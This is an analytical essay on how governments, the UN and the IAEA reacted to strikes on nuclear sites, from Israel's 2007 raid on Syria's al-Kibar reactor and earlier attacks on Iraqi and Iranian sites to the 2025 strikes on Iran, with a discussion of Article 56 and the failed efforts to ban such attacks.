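By early August 2007 the Syrians had finished the pump house and the pipeline for cooling water from the Euphrates. American analysts thought the reactor could start at any time, though they expected weeks or months of testing first.

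### Olmert's request and Bush's answer

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to have American forces bomb the reactor. Bush recalled in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he refused because his intelligence agencies could not say definitively that it was part of a weapons program.

The nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis discusses Hayden's advice to Bush in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), drawing on an account by the reporter Bob Woodward. Hayden told Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had been cooperating on a reactor program for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built this reactor and low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program. The CIA had found no plant for separating plutonium or making fuel. Hayden later said that he had framed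 his presentation to discourage a strike, and his analysts were glad they had not overreached as American intelligence had on Iraq's weapons.

Only Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American attack. After the Israeli strike, CIA specialists issued a commemorative coin with the words "No core/No war". Lewis explains that they had wanted to keep the reactor from starting up and to avoid a wider war.

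Lewis could not see why the missing plants reassured anybody. Syria had secretly built a reactor with no plausible civilian purpose, and the CIA might not have known where the other plants were. He was right about the fuel, since Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that the IAEA has since established that the Syrians made fuel for the reactor inside the country. But the agency's list of facilities that Syria should have declared does not include a reprocessing plant, so that part of the CIA's doubt still stands. Syria would have needed such a plant for a bomb, but it could have built one while the reactor was making its first plutonium.

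Bush wrote that Olmert did not ask him for a green light to attack and that he did not give one. The Israeli accounts reviewed in *The Al-Kibar Strike* (Chachko, 2018) went further, saying that the United States turned a blind eye to the operation and implicitly encouraged it. Bush knew what Olmert wanted and did not stop him, so the two versions disagree more about how to describe the US role than about what happened.

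### A strike that Assad could deny

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft entered Syria from the Mediterranean, flew along its northern edge and bombed the building. By several accounts, the Israelis disabled Syria's air defenses electronically on the way. The bombs brought down the central reactor hall. According to the American officials, Syria had not yet loaded any fuel. Israel had also timed its 1981 strike to come before fuel was loaded.

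Israel did not announce the strike. Hayden had feared that bombing the reactor would start a war, while Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, was sure that President Bashar al-Assad would not respond if Israel kept the operation covert and did not boast of it. Olmert reportedly telephoned Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and asked him to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another nuclear plant but planned no further attacks, and that Olmert would not draw attention to the incident if Assad did not.

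The Israeli military censor allowed journalists to repeat only what foreign media had already published. The United States confirmed the strike on 11 September, but Israel still said nothing. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, let the secret slip on television on 19 September by saying that he had supported the operation, and his colleagues rebuked him. The Israeli air force admitted hitting a military target "deep inside Syria" only on 2 October, after Assad had spoken publicly about the attack. The censor still banned any mention of what the target was.

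The United States also kept the strike secret. Bush wrote that he had suggested keeping the strike quiet for a while and then using it to isolate Syria, but Olmert wanted total secrecy so that nothing would force Assad to retaliate. The administration told 22 members of Congress that autumn and withheld its evidence from the rest for seven months. When it released the material, leading members of Congress complained of a "veil of secrecy", The Washington Times (2008) reported.

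Some observers suspected other motives for Israel's silence. Weitz records a view that the government wanted to avoid a debate over evidence that some American analysts thought too thin, and some lawyers took the silence as a sign that Israel doubted its legal case. Drawing on interviews that Olmert and his colleagues gave in 2018, Chachko concludes that they mainly wanted to avoid a war by leaving Assad free to deny that he had a nuclear program. They were defending their own decision, but American officials had given the same reason ten years earlier, and Israeli commentators had guessed it within weeks of the strike. There was a real danger of war. According to a leaked American cable, Syria put missiles with chemical warheads on high alert after the attack.

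### Syria's changing story

Israel had left Assad free to explain the strike as he chose, and his government gave several conflicting accounts of what happened that night.

| Date | Who spoke | What Israel had done |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2007 | Syria, in letters to the UN | Dropped munitions on the way out, with no casualties or damage |
| Some days later | Bashar Ja'afari, ambassador to the UN | Found no target and dropped bombs and fuel tanks to flee faster |
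| 30 September 2007 | Farouq al-Shara, vice president | Bombed an Arab League center for research on dry lands |
| 1 October 2007 | Assad, to the BBC | Bombed an unused military building |

The research center promptly denied that Israel had bombed it and called such reports "total inventions and lies". The Syrians never wavered in denying that they had a secret reactor. In October, an interpreter at a UN disarmament meeting mistranslated a Syrian delegate as saying that Israel had hit a nuclear facility, and Damascus immediately issued a categorical denial.

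Syria accused Israel of violating its airspace "in flagrant defiance of international law" in letters to the Secretary-General and the President of the Security Council (Syria's UN mission, *Annex to the identical letters dated 9 September 2007*, 2007). It named no target and did not ask the Council to meet. Syria's UN ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, rejected talk of a successful strike as "blah blah" (Ynet, *Syria brushes off report that IAF struck targets*). On 17 September, the Secretary-General's spokesperson told a briefing that the matter was now "in the hands of the Security Council" (quoted in ZNetwork, 2007), but the Council took no action.

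Syria could have asked for a Security Council debate, which no permanent member could have vetoed, and it had a strong complaint. Alon Liel, a retired Israeli diplomat quoted by Democracy Now!, said that Israel "did something illegal" and that Syria could make political capital out of it. UN News' *Syrian Foreign Minister says Security Council should condemn Israeli acts* (2007) reported that the minister, Walid al-Moualem, told the General Assembly that the failure to condemn Israel would encourage it to continue. But he too did not ask for a meeting, where other governments would have wanted to know what Israel had bombed. Bush later wrote that if the building had been an innocent laboratory, Assad would have been screaming at the Israelis at the UN.

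Syria was meanwhile clearing the ruins. From mid-September, workers cut holes in the building and removed equipment, often at night or under tarpaulins. On 10 October they blew up what was left, and by the end of the month they had covered the pit with earth. Later they put a light metal building on top. The demolition briefly exposed the reinforced concrete around the reactor vessel and the heat exchangers, which American analysts could compare with their photographs. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought it "very possible" that Syria had set off explosions to hinder an investigation.

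### What other governments said in 2007

In September, most governments did not know what Israel had hit. Weitz lists the theories reporters were considering: a nuclear site, arms on their way to Hezbollah in Lebanon, missiles with chemical warheads, or a rehearsal for an attack on Iran. Several Israeli experts doubted the nuclear explanation because Syria already had chemical weapons to deter Israel. The New York Times reported on 14 October that the target was a reactor, and on 23 October a private American institute published satellite images of the likely site.

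North Korea protested most loudly. A foreign ministry official called the raid a "very dangerous provocation" that violated Syria's sovereignty, and offered the Syrian people full support. Some commentators inferred that North Koreans had died in the bombing, but Weitz points out that the country's state media had condemned earlier Israeli flights over Syria in which nobody died. At a discussion summarized in the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the journalist Robin Wright suggested that Syria and North Korea had not protested because they feared publicity about their nuclear work. But North Korea did protest, and she was only partly right about Syria, which protested the violation of its airspace while hiding what the target was.

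Russia criticized the raid in public but did not help Syria take the matter further. Its deputy foreign minister, Alexander Sultanov, reportedly urged Damascus to do no more than send its letter to the UN.

The sources disagree about whether Iran defended Syria. *Syrian Airspace*, an editorial The Forward published soon after the raid, names Iran and North Korea as the only countries that came to Syria's defense. Weitz, writing on 1 November 2007, found that Iranian officials had made no formal comment. He quoted the speaker of Iran's parliament, who mentioned the "violation of the airspace of Syria" in October, but chiefly to deny that Israel had sent Iran a signal. In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's delegation to the IAEA recalled condemning Israel's attacks on Syria for "more than a decade", which does not settle what Iran said in 2007. Iranian politicians probably criticized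 the raid at the time, and the government probably did not condemn it formally until later. It had certainly done so by 2012, when the Non-Aligned Movement condemned the strike at a summit in Tehran.

Turkey's complaint was about its own territory. Israeli aircraft had dropped two fuel tanks on the Turkish side of the border, and Turkey demanded an explanation. In late October Olmert told his cabinet that he had apologized to Erdoğan for any violation of Turkish airspace. Israel also reportedly gave Turkey its evidence on the reactor, which Turkish officials took to Damascus, where the Syrians denied everything.

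Many of Israel's accusers in 1981 were Arab governments. In 2007 the secretary-general of the Arab League, Amr Moussa, spoke of "unacceptable maneuvers", but no Arab government except Syria's commented formally. The Egyptian weekly *Al-Ahram* called this the "synchronized silence of the Arab world". Clawson, an analyst at the Washington Institute, writes in *A litmus test for the IAEA* that no European government complained either, and concludes that other countries had tacitly accepted the raid. The record for 2007 does not support so strong a conclusion, because a government that did not know what Israel had bombed could hardly have accepted the bombing of a reactor.

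China and South Korea were focused on the six-party talks, in which they, the United States, Japan and Russia were trying to persuade North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Chinese officials reportedly postponed a session because they feared an American confrontation with North Korea over Syria. North Korea promised in early October not to transfer nuclear technology, and South Korea's negotiator, Chun Yung-woo, then asked what more there was to discuss. Bush also had reasons to protect the talks, and at press conferences he declined to discuss the strike or accuse North Korea of helping Syria.

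### The American disclosure and ElBaradei's criticism

On 24 April 2008 the Bush administration showed Congress, the IAEA and the press its photographs and a video that included a computer model of the reactor. An official said that the risk of Syrian retaliation had receded, and that the administration hoped to push North Korea to account fully for its nuclear work, strengthen the case against Iran's enrichment program and pressure Syria. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), the administration accused Syria of building a covert reactor "in defiance of its international obligations" and then burying the evidence. It did not criticize Israel or discuss whether the strike was lawful. At the briefing a senior official said, "We understand the Israeli action." In 1981, by contrast, the United States had voted to condemn Israel's strike on Osirak.

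Assad dismissed the evidence, asking whether anybody would put a nuclear site in the open desert without air defenses. Syria's ambassador in London recalled the American presentations on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which had turned out to be wrong. Governments had some reason for caution, but few cited these doubts to defend Syria. The Security Council discussed nonproliferation the day after the briefing, and nobody mentioned the strike. Nobody criticized it at that spring's preparatory meeting for the next NPT review either. At the discussion in July, the nonproliferation analyst Leonard Spector called the muted reaction "quite striking". This silence is better evidence of governments' attitudes than their silence in 2007, because they now had a detailed account of the target.

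Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, was the most prominent critic. In October 2007 he said that "to bomb first and then ask questions later" undermined the inspection system. After the American briefing, he criticized Israel for using force before inspectors could do their work, and the United States for withholding its information. He also said, in remarks quoted by VOA, that Syria was obliged to report "the planning and construction of any nuclear facility". He later said he was horrified by how little protest the strike had caused.

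His complaint about the United States is hard to answer. On 15 September 2007 the IAEA had said that it knew of no undeclared nuclear facility in Syria and expected any country with information to provide it. The United States had held the photographs since the spring. With them, inspectors could have asked to see the building while it was still standing, and Syria would have found a reactor vessel much harder to explain than a field of fresh earth. But inspectors might not have been able to stop the project, because they would have had to rely on a government that went on to obstruct them for years and a Security Council that never acted against it. Earlier disclosure would probably have exposed the reactor, but it might also have given Syria time to load the fuel.

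### The IAEA's investigation

Syria let inspectors visit the site in June 2008, about eight months after burying the ruins. They found particles of processed natural uranium, although ElBaradei had warned that they would probably find nothing. In November the agency reported that the building had resembled a reactor, though it could not yet be sure. By February 2009 its laboratories had identified about 80 particles. Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, replied that 80 particles in half a million tonnes of soil were not enough to accuse a country of building a reactor. Syria also claimed that the uranium had come from Israeli missiles.

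Othman's objection about the small number of particles was reasonable, but the agency had other evidence, including the photographs and the design of the water supply. Syria could have answered much of it by showing inspectors the debris it had removed and the three other locations they suspected of links to al-Kibar, but it refused. In spring 2011, ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, concluded that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor.

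The IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011, but the Security Council adopted no resolution and took no other action against Syria for building the reactor. The Council had also not debated Israel's attack on the reactor in 2007.

### Israel's admission in 2018

On 21 March 2018 Israel confirmed carrying out the strike and released photographs and cockpit video. Netanyahu, by then prime minister, restated the Begin doctrine, saying that Israel had kept Syria from developing a nuclear capability and that its policy toward such enemies remained consistent. Davenport suggested in *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike* that the timing might be connected with President Donald Trump's move toward abandoning the nuclear agreement with Iran, as Israel wanted.

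Israel's official admission gave other governments a new occasion to object, and they could no longer excuse silence by saying that Israel's role was unproven. Chachko, writing twelve days later, found no further condemnation, and no legal justification from Israel. Former officials talked at length about the discovery of the reactor, the quarrels over what to do and the anxious wait for Assad's response, but she found only a brief mention of one lawyer, the attorney general, who had helped draft the government's decision to strike. In 1981, by contrast, Israel had argued its legal case before the Security Council within a week.

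### What inspectors found after Assad

Syria's obstruction eased slightly in 2024, when Assad's government allowed the IAEA to take samples at the three related locations. At one of them, the agency found a significant number of processed natural uranium particles, some of them consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Shetty, 2025). Assad lost power that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised inspectors unrestricted access.

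On 17 July 2026, Syria told the IAEA about a site it had never declared. Grossi went there with a team of inspectors in August. He said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the 73 tonnes of uranium metal stored there (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). A Yongbyon-type reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so the 55 tonnes in fuel rods were roughly one full load. If the Syrians had finished the rods by September 2007, they could have fueled al-Kibar as soon as they had tested it.

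Inspectors also dug at al-Kibar and uncovered cooling works that fitted a reactor. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) lists three undeclared Syrian facilities that the agency had confirmed: a gas-cooled graphite reactor similar to Yongbyon, a plant that made its fuel and a place to store it. Grossi said the reactor's configuration was "very efficient" for producing weapons material, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". The case for a weapons program is still much stronger than the one Hayden presented in 2007, because Syria had made tonnes of fuel for a reactor that could not generate electricity and had hidden it behind walls.

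The Iranian delegation blamed Israel for the long delay at the Board's September meeting. It said that a deputy director general of the IAEA had acknowledged a week earlier that past attacks had impeded inspectors' access. Iran had a stake in the issue because Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, but ElBaradei had made a similar complaint in 2008. Syria's demolition and its years of refusals did at least as much to keep inspectors from the evidence.

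Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia proposed the resolution that ended Syria's non-compliance, and Murphy reports that the Board adopted it by consensus. The uranium is under IAEA seals and cameras, but governments still disagree about where it should go. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) suggests that it may be stored at "Site 99", whose entrances Israel bombed shortly after Assad's fall to keep others out. Israel has told the United States that it will not agree to leave nuclear material there. Syria's foreign minister says the country has a right to keep the uranium for civilian purposes, and Grossi has left the decision to Damascus.

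## Other attacks on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites, 1980 to 1993

Osirak and al-Kibar differ in so many ways that comparing them alone cannot show which difference explains the reactions. Iran, Iraq and the United States also bombed nuclear sites between 1980 and 1993. No UN or IAEA body formally condemned any of these attacks, although each had a feature that could have brought condemnation. Iran hit Osirak itself, Iraq hit sites in Iran, which complained for years, and the United States destroyed operating reactors.

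### Iran's raid on Osirak in 1980

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Eight days later four Iranian F-4 Phantoms crossed into Iraq. Two bombed a power station south of Baghdad, and the other two dropped twelve bombs on the nuclear center at Tuwaitha. They damaged cooling pipes, laboratories and training buildings but did only minor harm to Osirak, which was still under construction.

Accounts differ about what Iran was trying to do. In one, Iranian planners feared that the reactor already held fuel and targeted the buildings around it to avoid spreading radioactivity over Baghdad. In another, the pilots attacked Tuwaitha on their way back from a different target and did not know what it was. The pattern of damage fits the first account, but it would also fit a failed attempt to hit the reactor.

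Iraq accused Iran of cooperating with "the Zionist enemy" but did not take the raid to the UN or the IAEA. The General Assembly discussed radiological weapons that November without taking up the attack, and the IAEA issued no protest. The *Iran Statement at the Special Session of the IAEA Board of Governors* (Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, 2026) is therefore right that the agency first considered such attacks after Israel's strike.

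Iraq probably kept quiet because the damage was small and because any debate about Tuwaitha would soon have turned to its own invasion of Iran. Iran's legal position was also much stronger than Israel's. Iran was already resisting an armed attack, so Article 51 gave it a right to use force, and the only question was whether Tuwaitha was a lawful target. Iran never argued in detail that it was, and nobody asked it to.

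In 1981 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called Israel's strike on Osirak an attack on the safeguards regime. Iran's strike on the same site nine months earlier had drawn no such protest, although the same safeguards were in force.

### Iraq's strikes on Bushehr

Iran had two unfinished power reactors at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf. The West German company Kraftwerk Union had begun building them before the 1979 revolution. Iraq struck the site at least seven times between March 1984 and July 1988 and eventually wrecked much of it.

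After the first strike damaged a workshop, Iran asked for an urgent session of the IAEA Board. The agency's new Director General, Hans Blix, said in a letter published by the IAEA (1984) that he had passed the complaint to Iraq and asked for its comments. Iraq denied the attack. That June, Iran's delegate warned the Board that Iraq would strike again if it went unpunished. In February 1985 two missiles killed a worker at the plant, according to an Iranian complaint circulated by the United Nations (1985).

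In a reply that the United Nations also circulated, Blix told Iran that if Bushehr had contained fissionable material, the plant would have come under safeguards and the agency would have asked to inspect the material. This fairly described what inspectors could do, but Iran wanted a condemnation, which did not depend on inspectors. In 1983 the IAEA's General Conference had declared that states should explicitly prohibit "all armed attacks" on peaceful nuclear installations, as Mayhew (2025) notes in *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*. The quoted words make no exception for unfinished plants.

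Iraq denied attacking Iran's nuclear plant at Bushehr, so it could hardly justify the attacks. Five months after its first strike there, it was still pressing its complaint about Osirak in the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 August 1984 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1984). In January 1987 its ambassador in Bonn reportedly called Bushehr "a target for air attack", a remark that Iran passed on to the IAEA. Weeks later Iraq's delegate still referred to an "alleged" attack on the "so-called" power plant, in the IAEA's *Statement Made by the Governor from Iraq in the Board of Governors* (1987). According to Iranian telexes published by the IAEA (1987), an Iraqi military communiqué finally confirmed a strike that November.

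By then Iran said there was nuclear material at the plant and asked for inspectors and radiation experts. Blix said the material was not "a significant hazard to the public". The Security Council passed several resolutions calling for an end to the war, but none condemned the strikes on Bushehr. The strikes on an empty power station were a small part of a war that was killing hundreds of thousands of people. Even so, the contrast with Osirak shows that a complaint from the country attacked was not enough to secure condemnation.

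### The 1985 review conference

The two countries clashed over their complaints at the third NPT review conference, held in Geneva in September 1985. The parties hold these conferences every five years and try to adopt a final declaration by consensus, so one government can hold up agreement. The May 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail to agree on a declaration, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

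Iraq's ambassador was determined to secure some action against Israel over Osirak, according to the CIA's *The 1985 NPT Review Conference* (1986). He first demanded a separate resolution, then a passage in the declaration. On the conference's last day, a committee set up to settle hard questions rejected his demand for sanctions, and he accepted language that expressed "profound concern" and recalled Resolution 487.

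Iran then insisted on a sentence about Iraq's attacks on Bushehr, and Iraq objected. The argument lasted most of the night, and the delegates broke with their usual practice by voting on a motion to close the debate. At five in the morning Iran and Iraq agreed to delete the sentence, provided the conference printed their statements in annexes. The *Final Declaration of the Third Review Conference of the NPT* (1985) therefore mentions Israel's attack on Iraq but none of Iraq's attacks on Iran.

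Iraq kept its own conduct out of the declaration but gained little else, and the CIA thought Iraq had lost face. The IAEA's General Conference, which met immediately afterwards, blocked Iraq's renewed call for sanctions on Israel. Many delegates were tired of the subject, and the General Assembly passed its resolution against Israel by a smaller margin than the year before.

The declaration also said that if anyone attacked a "safeguarded nuclear facility", the Security Council "would have to act immediately" under the Charter. The permanent members that were the treaty's depositaries, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, should help it consider all appropriate measures, including those in Chapter VII. This wording covered the research reactors at Tuwaitha but excluded any plant not under safeguards, such as Bushehr in 1985 and, later, al-Kibar.

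### The American attacks of 1991 and 1993

The United States bombed those reactors in January 1991, when an American-led coalition began its air campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Coalition aircraft repeatedly hit Tuwaitha and also struck uranium enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. On 23 January General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Iraq's "two operating reactors" were "both gone". Israel had said in 1981 that it could not have bombed Osirak once the reactor was running, because of the fallout.

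The United States relied on Security Council Resolution 678 of November 1990, which authorized states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area. This gave it a much better legal basis than Israel had for either of its strikes, because the UN Charter allows the Council to authorize force. But the United States never explained how destroying research reactors would help to free Kuwait, and legal scholars still question the connection. Britain's prime minister, John Major, tried to make that connection by listing nuclear sites among the targets "that enable Iraq to make war". The resolution's reference to peace and security in the area allowed a broader argument, since an Iraqi bomb would have threatened both.

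Iraq had campaigned over the Osirak strike for a decade, but it said almost nothing about this bombing. Its embassy in Vienna did not report the bombing to the IAEA, and its ambassador said Iraq would not account for its safeguarded nuclear material while the air attacks continued. Blix asked for a statement but had not received one by the end of January. No government is known to have complained to the UN or the IAEA, and an American official said the United States might discuss the attacks at the UN but not at the IAEA.

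Iraq had reason to avoid the subject. It was running the secret enrichment program that inspectors uncovered after the war, and a full report on the damage would have drawn attention to sites it had never declared. Syria behaved in much the same way in 2007. Iraq also had little hope of winning a vote, since the Council had authorized the war against it.

The United States attacked Iraqi nuclear facilities again in January 1993, during a dispute over UN weapons inspections. The Security Council did not condemn that attack either. Despite the promise of 1985, it had taken no action when a permanent member bombed safeguarded reactors.

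### Article 56 and its gaps

The main treaty rule on bombing nuclear sites is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It governs how states fight and supplements the UN Charter's ban on force, which governs whether they may start fighting. The article prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe losses among civilians.

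The exception for nuclear plants is narrow but vague. Suppose Norland and Westria are at war and a Westrian nuclear power station supplies an air base. Norland may bomb the station only if its electricity gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and there is no other feasible way to stop that support. Mayhew cites a 1987 Red Cross commentary, according to which an attacker could cut the power lines instead. But Norland's commanders would initially decide what was feasible and whether the support was significant.

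The article does not cover research reactors, however radioactive, because they do not supply electricity. The distinction has some logic, since power reactors usually contain far more radioactive material, but the article also omits reprocessing plants and stores of used fuel, which can hold a great deal of it. The ordinary laws of war still apply to all of these sites, so an attacker must aim only at military objectives, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain.

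Article 56 would not have protected Osirak, al-Kibar or the reactors that the United States bombed, because none was a power station. Bushehr was meant to be one, but it had no fuel and so no radioactivity to release. The treaty also did not bind most of the attackers. Iraq joined it only in 2010, and Iran, Israel and the United States have never joined.

Several governments wanted a weak rule. An internal Pentagon review in 1977 called Article 56 "unacceptable" because it put humanitarian concerns ahead of military flexibility, according to Castelli (2025), in *Europe, Nuclear Risks, and the Politics of Restraint*. France and Britain later refused to promise absolute protection to plants that might help an enemy's war effort. Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, wrote in 1977 that the article's complexity was "necessary to adequately preserve essential military requirements", in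 a passage quoted by Castelli in *How can we protect nuclear facilities?*

### Why a general ban failed

In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. At the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1981, Sweden argued that the treaty should also forbid bombing reactors, because that could do the same harm. The Netherlands replied that the negotiators had a mandate to ban a type of weapon, not to regulate ordinary bombing that might release radiation. France, West Germany, Belgium, Italy and Britain supported the Dutch position.

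Supporters of a ban also disagreed about what it should cover. Pakistan and most developing countries wanted to include every nuclear installation, because they feared a ban limited to civilian sites would imply permission to bomb the rest. Sweden and the Netherlands thought such a broad ban would protect nuclear weapons programs outside the NPT. Japan proposed protecting only sites under IAEA safeguards, but the negotiators never reached agreement.

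In December 1990 the General Assembly considered a resolution calling for a conference to negotiate a ban on attacks on nuclear sites. The resolution had wide support, but France, Britain and Ireland abstained, partly because it did not properly distinguish safeguarded from unsafeguarded sites. The bombing of Tuwaitha began about six weeks later. By 1993 negotiators in Geneva had dropped the subject. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 governments focused on preventing terrorism, and the two nuclear security treaties they adopted in 2005 exempt the activities of armed forces during armed conflict.

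Smaller agreements did succeed. The African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty forbids its parties to attack nuclear installations in the zone. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, civilian or military, and they exchange lists of the sites' coordinates every year. Both gained from the agreement because each could bomb the other's reactors. The United States had much less to gain from a worldwide ban, since it was far more likely to bomb a reactor than to have one of its own bombed.

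### Did states want to keep the option?

In 2024 Castelli and Olamide Samuel, another scholar of nuclear politics, argued that influential states deliberately kept this law weak because they valued attacks on nuclear sites as a last resort against the spread of nuclear weapons. They describe the weakness as part of how the nonproliferation system is meant to work.

The American attacks fit this argument best. The United States had objected to Article 56, stayed out of the protocol and said in 1991 that it had "made no commitments" to spare nuclear facilities. It then bombed a country whose nuclear ambitions it feared. The worry that a broad ban would protect weapons programs also supports the argument.

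The objections to Article 56 support it less well. The Pentagon, France and Britain were thinking mainly about power stations that might supply an enemy's forces in an ordinary war, which has little to do with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland also fits poorly. It had criticized Israel's raid more effectively than any other government, and in 1985 it suggested new treaty rules to protect nuclear installations, yet it abstained in 1990. Ireland was neutral and had no bombers, so it was hardly keeping open the option of such an attack for itself, and its doubts about the drafting were probably sincere.

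The thesis explains little about the other two cases. Nobody has shown that governments ignored Iran's 1980 raid because they valued such attacks, and Iraq's own silence is a simpler explanation. The United States may have been content to see Bushehr in ruins, since it was trying to slow Iran's nuclear development, according to the CIA's 1986 memorandum. But Iran was isolated, the plant had no fuel in it for most of the war, and governments cared more about ending the fighting.

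Castelli and Samuel are probably right that powerful states did not want a comprehensive ban, and this largely explains why there is none. It does not explain why governments condemned some attacks and not others. The Security Council relied on the Charter's general ban on force to condemn Israel in 1981, so it did not need a special rule on reactors. That general ban was also in place when Iraq bombed Bushehr and when Israel bombed al-Kibar.

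## The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026

Israel's strike on Osirak, which it openly defended, was unanimously condemned, while its strike on al-Kibar, which it hid, drew very little condemnation. In Iran, the attackers announced and defended their strikes, the main targets were declared sites under IAEA safeguards, and Iran protested at once. If these features were enough to bring condemnation, the strikes on Iran should have brought it, but the United States, one of the attackers, could veto any Security Council resolution against it.

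### Twelve days in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The Board based its finding on uranium traces at undeclared locations, which Iran had never properly explained. Iran's case therefore fell between those of Iraq, which inspectors had cleared in 1981, and Syria, which had hidden a whole reactor.

Israel worried more about a stock that Iran had declared. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the war began. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, and no other state without nuclear weapons was making 60 percent material. The stock contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms each, though Iran would first have had to enrich it further and build the weapons.

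On 13 June 2025 Israeli aircraft struck the enrichment plant at Natanz and the nuclear complex at Esfahan, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israeli cities and bases. Early on 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Esfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

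An enrichment plant is less dangerous to bomb than a running reactor. It has no chain reaction, so it holds no used fuel. The main hazard is uranium hexafluoride, a toxic compound that does most of its harm close by. The IAEA detected no rise in radiation outside the sites. Israel therefore did not have to strike the plants before fuel was loaded, as it had with the reactors in 1981 and 2007, and could not use that deadline to argue for haste. Fuel still influenced which reactors it attacked. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor near Arak, which had no fuel, and spared the working power station at Bushehr.

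The strikes on Iran appear to have been the first on large enrichment plants that were both running and under safeguards, since the Iraqi plants that the coalition hit in 1991 were secret. Some commentators have called them the first strikes on operating nuclear facilities of any kind, but the United States had bombed two operating reactors at Tuwaitha in 1991, and Russian troops attacked and seized a working nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine in March 2022.

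### The legal grounds in 2025

Syria did not ask the Security Council to meet in 2007, but Iran did so three times in June 2025. According to Security Council Report's *July 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), a bulletin from an independent group that follows the Council, Iran's requests led to emergency meetings on 13, 20 and 22 June. Russia supported all three requests, and China supported the first two.

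Israeli ministers loosely called the attack "pre-emptive". Prime Minister Netanyahu said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, or perhaps within a few months, but this was not a claim about when Iran would use one. In a letter of 17 June, Israel told the Council that it had acted against an existential and imminent threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programs. Israeli officials also argued that the two countries were already at war, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024 and armed the groups fighting it in Lebanon, Gaza and Yemen.

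The United States reported its own strikes to the Council on 27 June, citing the right of self-defense, including the collective defense of Israel. It said it had aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop Iran from acquiring and using a nuclear weapon. In 1981 the United States had voted to condemn Israel for the Osirak raid, which had much the same aim.

American intelligence only partly supported this case. In March 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Trump later said she was wrong about the first point.

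Israel's Western allies mostly avoided the legal question. The G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and called Iran the main source of instability in the region. President Emmanuel Macron of France was more candid, saying that neutralizing Iran's nuclear sites might be seen as legitimate but that the American strikes had no legal framework.

About twenty Arab and Muslim governments jointly condemned Israel's attacks, among them Saudi Arabia and Egypt, which had said nothing about al-Kibar in 2007. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law but did not name the attackers.

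### The IAEA's position

Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, briefed the Council at all three emergency meetings. He said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances, and cited General Conference resolutions stating that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear plant violates the UN Charter. On 20 June he warned that a direct hit on Bushehr could release a great deal of radioactivity. He told CNN that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb.

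Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), did not condemn Israel or the United States by name. In 1981, the agency's Board had condemned Israel within five days of the Osirak strike. In June 2025, the Board held a special session at Russia's request but passed no resolution against the attackers.

Iran tried again at the agency's General Conference that September, with a draft resolution prohibiting attacks on nuclear facilities. Russia and China were among the co-sponsors. Western diplomats said American officials had raised the possibility of cutting US funding for the agency if the Conference adopted the draft and went on to restrict Israel's rights. Iran withdrew the draft before a vote. As in 1981, the United States had no veto at the Conference, but it was the agency's largest contributor, and the threat to cut its funding may have been nearly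 as effective as a veto.

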